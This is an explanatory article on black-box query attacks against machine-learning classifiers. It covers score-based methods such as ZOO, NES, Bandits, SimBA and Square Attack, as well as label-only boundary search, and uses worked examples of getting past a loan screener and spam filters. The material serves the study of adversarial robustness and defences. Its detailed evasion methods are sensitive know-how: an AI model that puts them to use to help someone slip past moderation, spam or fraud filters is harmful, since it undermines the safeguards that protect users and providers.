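# Black-box query attacks on a model's decisions, and the limits that reduce them

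## What can a user learn from a model's answers?

In a black-box query attack, an attacker sends inputs to a machine-learning model and studies its answers to get the decision they want. The targets are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or approved or rejected for a loan application. Companies run many classifiers on their own servers and let customers reach them only through an interface. The customer submits an input and reads the answer, while the code, training data and parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) stay with the provider. A query is one input with its answer. Black-box access means that a user can send inputs and read answers but see nothing else.

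*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the wider problem to before these services existed, citing a theoretical paper from 1988 and work from 2004 on getting altered messages past simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for fooling neural networks, but it required full access to the model's internals. An outsider has less information, and how much depends on what the service includes in its answers.

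### From an input to an answer

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the figures on a form. From these it computes one internal score per class, which engineers call a logit and which can be any size, positive or negative. Many classifiers then convert the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

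Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and n is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. Suppose an email sorter has four labels, and for one message it computes logits of 3 for "spam", 2 for "promotion", 1 for "newsletter" and 0 for "personal". Softmax turns these into 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

The service then turns the scores into a decision. It may pick the class with the highest score, which here is spam. Or it may compare one score with a threshold. For example, if it sends a message to the junk folder only when the spam score reaches 0.9, this message goes to the inbox.

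A confidence score is a number that a model returns with a label. It may look like a probability without being one, and even scores that add up to 1 can be a poor guide to how often the model is right. An attacker can still use the score as long as it tends to rise when the input moves towards the label the attacker wants.

To change the model's decision, an attacker has to close the margin, which is the current label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. For the message above, the margin is 0.644 − 0.237, or 0.407. If a spammer specifically needs the label "personal", the margin is the current label's score minus the score for "personal", or 0.612.

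### A screening model with two inputs

Real classifiers may take thousands of numbers as input, which makes them impossible to draw. A model with two inputs has most of the features that matter. Let a lender score applicants on two figures from a form, a and b, say income and length of employment in suitable units, and compute

p = σ(2a + b − 4), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ is softmax for two classes with one logit fixed at 0, and the whole model is called logistic regression. The lender accepts an application when p is at least 0.5. An applicant at (1, 1) has a logit of 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, which gives p = 0.269, so the lender rejects the application.

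The score equals 0.5 exactly where 2a + b = 4. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. It runs from a = 2 on one axis to b = 4 on the other, and in a grid of scores it shows up as a diagonal:

| | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4 | **0.500** | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| b = 3 | 0.269 | **0.500** | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
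| b = 2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | **0.500** | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| b = 1 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | **0.500** | 0.731 |
| b = 0 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | **0.500** |

The model accepts every point on or above the diagonal and rejects every point below it. For a neural network that sorts photographs, the boundary is a surface, often curved, in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. An attacker has to find a nearby point on the other side of that surface, just as the applicant has to find one across the diagonal.

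### What counts as a small change

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) express this formally in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers. Let f(x) be the model's label for input x, c(x) the true label, and δ the change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) equals a particular label the attacker chose beforehand. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels, but they differ greatly when there are thousands, because the nearest decision boundary may lead to a class the attacker has no use for.

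The definition assumes, as Suya and colleagues state, that the change does not alter the true label. A photograph of a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a dog. The lender's case is less clear, because the model is right to answer differently when an applicant really earns more than last year, but entering the same numbers falsely is an attack.

The perturbation budget, written ε, quantifies "slightly" by setting the largest change the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the distance measure. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, regardless of how many others change.

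For the applicant at (1, 1), the distance to the boundary depends on the measure. The nearest boundary point in ℓ2 is (1.4, 1.2), at a distance of 1/√5, or about 0.447. In ℓ∞ it is (1.333, 1.333), at a distance of one third, because ℓ∞ counts only the larger of the two changes, so both figures can move by the full amount. A budget of 0.4 is therefore enough to reach the boundary under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2, and a claim that an attack "succeeded within 0.4" means little unless the reader knows which distance it refers to.

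Image research favours these distances because a tiny change to many pixels can be invisible. In the experiments in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) let each pixel value change by at most 0.05 (ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞). These distances are less suitable for other inputs, because a program file must still run after the attacker alters it and a sentence must keep its meaning. Vassilev and colleagues point out that methods that work on images often produce impossible inputs when researchers apply them to network traffic or software.

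### Four kinds of answer

Services differ in how much of the internal computation they pass on. For the example email, the possibilities look like this:

| Kind of answer | What comes back | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | spam 0.644, promotion 0.237, newsletter 0.087, personal 0.032 | the parameters and the training data |
| A few top scores (here two) | spam 0.644, promotion 0.237 | how the other two labels divide the remaining 0.119 |
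| Top label with its score | spam 0.644 | which label comes second, and how close it is |
| Label only | spam | how close any rival is |

Returning a score for every class is practical when there are few classes. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation of a free service that checks text and images for harmful content, describes an answer with an overall flag, plus a true-or-false label and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. In its worked example, a frame from a war film, "violence" scores 0.8599265510337075 and is flagged, while "graphic violence" scores about 0.377 and is not. The two scores add up to more than 1, so they cannot be shares of a single softmax, and an image can score high in several categories at once. The answer doesn't list the thresholds for flagging, but it shows that the one for violence is no higher than 0.86 and the one for graphic violence is above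 0.377. With sixteen decimal places, the score can also show the effect of a change to the input that is far too small to alter any label.

A service with thousands of labels usually returns only the highest-scoring ones. The documentation for Google Cloud's image-labelling service shows a picture labelled "Street" with a score of 0.87294734, followed by further labels. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked this service in 2018, it returned at most ten labels out of several thousand, the number varied from query to query, and the scores did not add up to 1. A short list especially hinders targeted attacks, because if the wanted label is not on it, the attacker cannot see whether a change has brought that label nearer. Suya and colleagues judged a short list to be the kind of answer an attacker is most likely to get from a deployed classifier, but among the 164 attacks they surveyed, up to 2023,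 they found only one designed for it.

A single label with its score is the shortest such list. It leaves out most of the scores when a model has many classes, but it hides nothing when there are only two classes and their scores add up to 1, because the user can work out the missing score by subtraction. If the lender's model returns "reject, 0.731", for example, the acceptance score is 0.269.

The last kind of answer is a bare label, with no score. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition tool that reports only a match or a mismatch. Ilyas and colleagues point to photo apps that tag pictures without giving scores, though an app that lists its tags in order of confidence still lets the user see a label move up the ranking. In the lender's model, raising a from 1 to 1.1 increases the score from 0.269 to 0.310. An applicant who can see the score knows that the change helped,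 while one who sees only labels reads "reject" both times. The second applicant learns about the boundary's location only when two inputs get different labels, which shows that it passes somewhere between them. That is enough for an attack, but the attack takes more queries.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks across this range into two types. In a score-based attack, the attacker obtains confidence scores or logits. In a decision-based attack, also called hard-label or label-only, the attacker obtains only the final label. The division is convenient, but it groups services that return every score with those that return only the top score, which an attacker would not regard as equivalent.

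### Query attacks among other attacks

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion means changing a model's decision by altering its input. Vassilev and colleagues count it as a violation of integrity, because the system works but produces the result the attacker chose. Query access is a capability, which they define as the ability to submit queries to a trained model and receive its predictions, as labels or confidences. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole system, through gray-box mixtures to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing about how the provider built the model.

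An attacker who knows the numbers in the lender's model (2, 1 and −4) can work out on paper, without any queries, that (1.4, 1.2) is the nearest accepted point. Few real attackers have this full knowledge, and researchers study such white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks knowledge of the target model uses a surrogate, a copy or substitute that they own and can inspect. The attacker constructs an adversarial example against the surrogate and hopes that it also fools the target. Suppose the surrogate's boundary is 3a + b = 5. The nearest crossing from (1, 1) is then (1.3, 1.1), but the lender's real model gives that point a score of 0.426 and rejects it. A change about 43 percent larger in the same direction would have worked. Success depends on how closely the two boundaries agree near the input in question, as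 Suya and colleagues note. In its pure form, the method sends the target nothing until the final attempt, so it is the only option for attackers who cannot query the target, such as a malware writer without access to the victim's scanner. Hybrid attacks combine transfer and query methods, using a surrogate to find promising changes and queries to test them.

Other attackers use queries to steal information. In model extraction, they try to recover the model's structure and parameters. Three queries are enough to extract the lender's model if it returns exact scores. Inverting the sigmoid with ln(p / (1 − p)) gives 2a + b − 4, so queries at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give −4, −2 and −3. The first value is the intercept, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and 1. Researchers have extracted models of this type, along with decision trees and neural networks, from online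 services. Extraction is much harder for large networks, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general.

A rejected applicant doesn't need to extract the model to change the decision. Extraction requires a copy that matches the model everywhere, while an attack on one decision only has to find one point near one input where the decision changes. How hard a model is to copy therefore doesn't show how hard it is to fool. Extraction can still help with such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues observe that it is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy can continue with white-box methods and make no further queries.

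Attacks on the training data have less in common with attacks on a model's decisions. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Revealing that alone can be damaging if the set consists of patients with a rare disease. Data reconstruction tries to recover the contents of the records. A model can leak this information even if it labels every input correctly, and the people harmed are those in the data, who may never have used the service. These attacks therefore need different remedies. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single training record, bounds the success of membership inference, but it does not stop the rejected applicant at (1, 1) from looking for a way across the line.

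## How do confidence scores guide the search for a chosen decision?

A rejected applicant who sees the lender's score can make small changes to the form and compare how much each one helps. Attackers do the same with image classifiers that take hundreds of thousands of input values, where the difficulty is learning enough from each query.

### A number to reduce

An attacker who can see scores tries to reduce the margin. Let s(x, k) be the score of class k for input x, y the label the attacker wants to escape, and t the wanted label in a targeted attack. In symbols, the two forms of the margin are:

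untargeted: L(x) = s(x, y) − [highest s(x, k) among all k ≠ y]

targeted: L(x) = [highest s(x, k) among all k ≠ t] − s(x, t)

Researchers call L the margin loss, where a loss is any quantity that someone wants to minimize. Both forms of L are negative exactly when the attack succeeds, so the attacker looks for an input within the perturbation budget that makes L negative. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) also set a fixed limit on the number of queries for the whole search.

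The strongest rival can change during a targeted search. If the score for "promotion" overtakes the score for "spam" while the spammer is working towards "personal", the spammer has to raise the score for "personal" above that of "promotion" instead.

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) take the logarithm of each score before subtracting. A well-trained network often gives nearly all of its score to one class, so the other scores are close to zero and changes in them are hard to see. Logarithms keep the scores in the same order but spread out the small ones. When a service returns only softmax scores, the attacker can still recover the differences between logits, because the shared denominator cancels when one log score is subtracted from another. For the example email, ln 0.644 − ln 0.237 is 1, which matches the difference between the logits for "spam" (3) and "promotion" (2).

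### Three queries to the lender

With two labels the margin is 1 − 2p, so raising the acceptance score p lowers the margin. The applicant already has the score at (1, 1), which is 0.269. A second query at (1.1, 1) returns 0.310, and a third at (1, 1.1) returns 0.289. The score rises by 0.041 and 0.020 respectively, so an increase in a raises it about twice as much as the same increase in b.

The slopes, one for each input number, form the gradient, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, here (2, 1). Following it from (1, 1) leads to the boundary at (1.4, 1.2), the nearest accepted point in ℓ2. Three queries were enough to find this direction. An applicant who knows that the score comes from a sigmoid can also calculate the distance to the boundary. Otherwise, the applicant can move along the line until the label changes.

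If the budget is measured in ℓ∞, only the signs of the slopes matter. Both slopes are positive, so the applicant raises both figures equally until the label changes.

The measured ratio was 2.04 rather than exactly 2 because the sigmoid is curved. Dividing the rise of 0.041 by the change of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.411 for a, when the true slope at (1, 1) is 0.393. Querying on both sides of the point removes most of this error:

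slope for input i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score or loss, h is a small step, and eᵢ is a change of 1 in input i and 0 in all the others. The formula gives a finite difference, which is a slope calculated from two nearby values. Queries at (1.1, 1) and (0.9, 1) give a slope of 0.393, correct to three decimals.

The lender's boundary is a straight line, so one measurement of its direction is valid everywhere. In a neural network, the slopes change as the input changes, so the attacker has to measure them, take a small step and measure again, sometimes hundreds of times.

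### Half a million queries for one gradient

Inception-v3, an image classifier that researchers often use as a test target, takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 268,203 inputs in all. Estimating a single gradient with two queries per input takes 536,406 queries. Changing each input in only one direction would still take 268,204, one for each input and one for the unchanged image.

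Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks, call *ZOO* one of the first widely accepted query attacks of this kind. In *ZOO*, Chen and colleagues avoided the full measurement by using each slope as soon as they had measured it. They picked an input number at random, measured its slope with two queries, changed the number and moved on to another. Optimisation researchers call this coordinate descent. In practice, Chen and colleagues handled 128 numbers at a time.

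They also cut the number of unknowns in the search from 268,203 to 3,072 by building a coarse noise pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and stretching it over the whole image, instead of altering each pixel separately. For difficult images, they made the pattern finer in stages and used more queries on regions where earlier changes had been large.

The untargeted attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9 percent of 150 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection whose usual classification task has 1,000 classes. A white-box attack succeeded on 100 percent. The black-box attack's average ℓ2 change was about three times as large as the white-box attack's (1.20 against 0.37). It ran for at most 1,500 rounds, which allowed up to 384,000 queries per image.

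Chen and colleagues ran their targeted test on this network with a single photograph, which they picked because the untargeted attack had failed on it. Inception-v3 labelled it "bagel" with a score of 97.0 percent, and the target, "grand piano", started at 0.0006 percent. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed when they left out the staged refinement of the grid. In the finished image, "grand piano" led with just over 0.6 percent, "bagel" had about 0.6 percent, and other labels shared nearly 99 percent. The attack only had to put "grand piano" slightly ahead of every other label, so it could succeed without giving it a high score. One photograph gives no success rate, but it shows that a targeted attack in 2017 could take millions of queries.

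### Random directions in opposite pairs

A single query can test a change to every pixel at once. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function whose slopes are unavailable. The attacker draws a random pattern u with one number for every input, adds a small multiple of it to the image, subtracts the same multiple from the original, and compares the two scores. The difference gives the slope along u. With m such pairs, the estimate of the gradient is

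ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) × Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where σ is the size of the test change and the sum runs over the m random patterns. Each pattern counts in proportion to how much it moved the score. An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), shows that this amounts to taking finite differences along random directions instead of along one input at a time.

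A single pair of queries to the lender's model shows how the estimate can be wrong but still useful. Suppose the random direction is (0.6, −0.8) and σ is 0.1. The two queries, at (1.06, 0.92) and (0.94, 1.08), return 0.277 and 0.261, so the slope along the direction is about 0.079. The estimate is 0.079 × (0.6, −0.8), or (0.047, −0.063). Its sign for b is wrong, but a small step along it still raises the score because the gain from raising a outweighs the loss from lowering b. If the slope had been negative, multiplying by it would have reversed the direction. A pair can therefore be nearly useless, but with a small enough step, its estimate doesn't point towards a lower score.

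With the estimate in hand, the attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed amount η in the direction that lowers the loss, and then clips the result:

new x = clip(x − η · sign(ĝ))

The projection step clips any value outside the perturbation budget back to the nearest limit. With a budget of 0.05, a pixel that began at 0.40 must stay between 0.35 and 0.45. Ilyas and colleagues used steps of 0.01, so five steps in the same direction bring a pixel to its limit, and later steps can only leave it there or move it back.

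The attack used 25 pairs, or 50 queries, for each step. On 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target label, it succeeded 99.2 percent of the time with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. The 2017 version gives the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority of hard images accounted for a large part of the queries. These figures apply when the service returns every score, and the number of queries needed rises steeply when it returns less.

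Ilyas and colleagues estimated that their attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as *ZOO*. They did not compare the two directly, because the attacks use different distance measures to limit the change to the image, but the choice of measure is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 2017 version of the paper also tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, where it needed a mean of 4,910 queries. The ImageNet inputs have 87 times as many numbers, yet the attack needed only about five times as many queries. The networks and the number of classes also differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the number of queries clearly did not grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

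### Why a poor estimate is good enough

Twenty-five random directions contain very little information about a gradient in 268,203 dimensions. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For m random directions in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is about √(m/d). Here that is √(25 / 268,203), or about 0.01, so the angle between the estimate and the direction the attacker wants is about 89.5 degrees.

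Over many steps, however, the useful parts add up, while the sideways errors are random and mostly cancel. If the true gradient stayed the same throughout, 231 steps would use 5,775 random directions, and the cosine between the total movement and the gradient would reach about 0.15.

The perturbation budget is also large enough that an attack can succeed even when most of the permitted change achieves nothing. A change of 0.05 to each of 268,203 numbers has an ℓ2 length of about 26. The white-box attack in Chen and colleagues' comparison needed an average ℓ2 change of only 0.37 to get a wrong label from the same network. An attacker whose movement has a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient still moves about 3.9 in the useful direction, roughly ten times the 0.37 that the white-box attack needed. This calculation is rough, because the gradient changes along the way and a chosen label is usually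 further away than the nearest wrong one.

An experiment in *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) supports this. The researchers took the true gradient, kept the correct sign for a random 20 percent of the input coordinates and set the other signs at random. A single step of 0.05 in that direction made the classifier mislabel more than 60 percent of 1,000 images. Such a direction has a cosine of at most about 0.2 with the true gradient, which is far higher than one NES estimate achieves but close to what the accumulated steps would reach.

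The same paper proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best available estimator when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Any large improvement therefore had to come from knowing something about gradients in advance, and the researchers measured two regularities that help:

- From one step to the next the gradient barely turns. Successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.9, so an old estimate is a good starting point for a new one.
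- Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. The attacker can treat a square tile of pixels as one unknown, which divides the size of the problem by the number of pixels in the tile.

Tiles help for the same reason as the coarse grid in *ZOO*: they reduce the number of unknowns to estimate. With 3,072 unknowns, 25 random directions give an estimate whose cosine with the part of the gradient that the grid can represent is about 0.09, nine times the cosine for the full image.

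Their method, called Bandits, builds in both regularities. The attacker keeps a running estimate of the gradient, corrects it after each opposite pair of queries, and moves the image along it. The researchers compared it with NES in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| Method | Attacks that failed | Mean queries when successful | Mean queries on images where NES succeeded |
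|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, running estimate only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, running estimate and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Adding the running estimate halves the failures but slightly raises the mean in the third column, because the mean now includes hard images on which NES had failed. Averages over successful attacks can therefore make a better attack look worse. The table also shows that NES needs 1,735 queries on average when any wrong label counts as success, compared with the 11,550 that was typical for a targeted attack.

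### Trying a change and keeping it if it helps

An attacker can also use random search, which needs no gradient. They try a change and keep it only if the loss falls. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, classifies two well-known methods, SimBA and Square Attack, as random search.

In SimBA, an attack by Guo and colleagues, the attacker starts with a fixed set of patterns at right angles to one another, picks one at random and adds a little of it to the image. If the score of the true label falls, the change stays. Otherwise the attacker tries subtracting the pattern, and drops it if that doesn't help either. An update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average. Because the patterns are at right angles, the size of the total change is easy to predict. For example, 100 kept changes of size 0.2 give an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 × √100 = 2.

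The choice of patterns strongly affects how many queries an attack needs. When a pattern changed one colour of one pixel, adding or subtracting it lowered the true label's score in 73 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for smooth, wave-like patterns spread over the whole image. The wave-like patterns cut the median number of queries for an untargeted attack on ImageNet from 944 to 582.

In targeted attacks, the waves lowered the median from 7,038 queries to 4,854, but about 2.5 percent of the images remained unsolved after 60,000 queries, whereas single pixels eventually worked on all of them. For some images, no combination of smooth waves works. The coarse grid in *ZOO* had the same weakness, for example on the bagel photograph.

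Researchers have since tried to find better patterns. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports that patterns extracted from gradients easily beat single pixels but did only about as well as the smooth waves, which suggests that choosing a different fixed set of patterns would improve the attack little. SimBA is still used as a baseline, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a strong one.

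In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) identified two weaknesses in SimBA. Its steps are small, and a later step cannot undo a bad one because every pattern is at right angles to the rest. Their ℓ∞ attack uses the full budget from the first query, which covers the image in vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value raised or lowered by the maximum allowed. The attacker then picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and queries again, keeping the new square only if the margin loss falls. The squares start at 5 percent of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule, and later squares can overwrite earlier ones.

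Squares suit many image networks because the first layer of a convolutional network passes small square filters over the image, and a filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole field. If the filter is 3 × 3 and the attacker may alter 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square has room for 16 complete filter positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle for 14, and a 2 × 18 strip for none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a shape as close as possible to a square holds the most complete filter positions.

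They then changed one design choice at a time, using 1,000 images and a network called ResNet-50. The attack averaged 401 queries when it altered the same number of pixels scattered at random, each with its own sign. Gathering the pixels into squares reduced the average to 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign within the square reduced it to 73. Removing the opening stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

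The main comparison covered untargeted attacks on three networks with a budget of 0.05 in ℓ∞ and at most 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the share of failed attacks and the mean number of queries in the successful ones:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 queries | 1.4%, 727 queries | 2.0%, 394 queries |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 queries | 0.0%, 73 queries | 0.0%, 31 queries |

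Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half the successful attacks. This low number is due as much to the fragility of these networks, which had no special protection, as to the search.

Square Attack's advantage was smaller under an ℓ2 budget of 5. On Inception-v3, it failed on 7.1 percent of images, while SimBA with smooth waves failed on 35.5 percent. Square Attack's successes took more queries on average, 1,100 against SimBA's 651, again because they included hard images that SimBA failed on. On the images that Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all solved, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647.

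Random search also works against some defended networks whose gradients give little or no useful guidance. This condition, called gradient masking, can mislead even a white-box attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier with this property, allowing an ℓ2 change of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 random restarts left 36.0 percent of the digits correctly classified. Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and no access to the model's internals, left 2.4 percent. A provider therefore cannot rely on gradient masking to stop an attacker who only compares scores.

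### Choosing which rival to promote

*Mitigating Black-box Score-based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient estimation and random search as the two common ways to reduce the margin. It also discusses newer methods, including BruSLeAttack (2024), which alters only a few pixels and uses the results of earlier replacements to choose the next ones.

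Other work changes the attack's loss. SimBA lowers the true label's score without regard to which other label gains. In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (OTS), Tariolle and Yger (2026) argue that this wastes queries because the search drifts from one wrong label to another without reaching any of them quickly, a problem they call class drift. OTS runs the untargeted attack briefly, identifies the wrong label with the highest score, and targets that label for the rest of the search.

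They tested it in 4,500 runs with five ImageNet classifiers, three attacks and 100 images per classifier. They ran each attack on each image in its plain form, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target, which was the label that the plain attack had eventually reached. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞. SimBA and Square Attack had at most 10,000 rounds, and Bandits had at most 5,000.

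For this test Tariolle and Yger replaced Square Attack's usual margin loss with cross-entropy, which in an untargeted attack means lowering the logarithm of the true label's score. Like SimBA's rule, it takes no account of which rival gains. (For targeted attacks Square Attack uses cross-entropy anyway, as Mahmood and Rathbun set out, and there the loss does single out one label to raise.) The success rates were as follows:

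| Attack | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, OTS | All five models, plain | All five models, OTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| Square Attack with cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 37% | 34% |

The gains are largest on ResNet-50, the hardest of the five models for both random-search attacks, where OTS comes within a point of the oracle. Bandits gains nothing, and Tariolle and Yger argue this is because an attack that estimates gradients already has a consistent direction.

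OTS also made no difference when Tariolle and Yger restored Square Attack's usual margin loss. On ResNet-50 with up to 15,000 queries, this version succeeded on 98.7 percent of images with or without OTS, while OTS raised the cross-entropy version's success rate from 85.0 to 98.0 percent. The margin loss compares the true label with its strongest rival at every step, so it already does what OTS adds. They therefore describe OTS as a substitute for the margin loss.

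They argue that it is still needed because the margin loss requires logits, which a service may not return. That argument is weak for softmax scores, since subtracting two log scores gives the difference between their logits, and Chen and colleagues were using log scores in 2017. An attacker who can see the scores of the true label and the highest-scoring other label can minimise the margin from the start.

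On two networks trained to resist adversarial examples, OTS had no significant effect. SimBA succeeded on 22 to 28 percent of images and Square Attack on 56 to 70 percent, with or without a target. On the ResNet-50 network, attacks on most images either succeeded within 100 rounds or failed to succeed before the limit, so a better choice of rival could have helped in only a few cases.

The choice of target strongly affects success on ordinary networks. When Tariolle and Yger aimed at a random wrong label on ResNet-50, the success rate fell to 14 percent for SimBA and 53 percent for Square Attack, well below the plain attacks. Aiming from the start at the runner-up label for the unaltered image worked almost as well as OTS. With SimBA it succeeded 79 percent of the time, against 80 percent for OTS, and with Square Attack both succeeded 96 percent of the time. Most of the benefit therefore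 comes from knowing which label is in second place, which any service that returns its top two labels reveals in its first answer.

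## How can labels alone be enough?

An applicant who sees only "accept" or "reject" can still measure the distance to the decision boundary, where the label changes. When one point on a line gets "reject" and another gets "accept", a query at the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing. The applicant can repeat this on smaller and smaller intervals, a method called binary search, to locate the crossing as precisely as they like.

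### Distances in place of slopes

Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) knows that the lender would accept if either a or b rose by 2. Raising a by 1 gets "accept", by 0.5 also gets "accept", and by 0.25 gets "reject". Five more queries narrow the boundary's distance along a to between 0.492 and 0.5. The same search on b narrows it to between 0.992 and 1. If the applicant uses the accepted end of each interval, the boundary is 0.5 away along a and 1 away along b.

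The more weight the model gives an input, the closer the boundary is along that input. The applicant's logit is −1, and raising an input with weight w by a distance t adds wt to it, so the label changes when t = 1/w. The distances here are 0.5 and 1, and their inverses, 2 and 1, give the same direction as the scores did. From another starting point, both distances would change by the same factor, so the ratio of their inverses would still be 2 to 1. The two crossings, (1.5, 1) and (1, 2), also determine the boundary line, so the applicant can calculate the nearest accepted point, (1.4, 1.2), without further queries.

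A binary search takes log₂(range / tolerance) queries, rounded up. With a range of 2 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 8 queries per axis and 16 for both axes, while an applicant who saw scores needed 3. A tolerance a hundred times finer takes only 7 more queries per axis.

### What Lowd and Meek proved

The idea is older than the attacks on neural networks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and wants the least damaging change that gets it past a filter. They define the cost of a message x as

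a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the ideal message and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would cost more than removing most other words.

The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and may query any combination of features. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that this is idealised, because a real spammer has to guess which features the filter uses. The attacker must find a passing message whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. The number of queries may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting messages. Lowd and Meek call this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, although the attacker doesn't have to recover the whole classifier.

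For linear classifiers with continuous features, they prove that an attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any ε above zero. The proof is an algorithm much like the applicant's search:

1. Turn the blocked message into the passing one, a feature at a time, until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. Use binary search on that feature to get very close to the boundary, then step back a known distance.
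3. Search along every other feature from there. The distances to the boundary give the relative weights.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Changing a single feature is enough because the total cost is the sum of the costs of each change. If both of the lender's figures cost the same to change, raising a by 0.5 costs 0.5, while moving to (1.4, 1.2) costs 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If changing a cost three times as much as changing b, it would be better for the applicant to raise b by 1.

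Words in an email are harder, because a word is either present or absent and there is no midpoint to query. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. When all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Starting from a message that passes, the attacker undoes any unnecessary change and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still passes. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes could replace two of the current ones, so the search would not have stopped.

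They tested this method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 simulated attacks for each combination of filter and word list. More than half of the successful attacks found a message within 17 percent of the lowest cost, and the worst found one 50 percent above it. With a list of 1,000 random English words, the median attack on the easier filter took about 9,000 queries and changed 12 words. These results exclude attacks in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the label, which were 16.3 percent of attacks on one filter and 27.6 percent on the other.

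Labels alone are not enough against some classifiers. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes exactly two messages, and the attacker knows only the less useful one. The filter gives every other message the same label, so the attacker can find the more useful one only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

### Why a neural network needs repeated measurements

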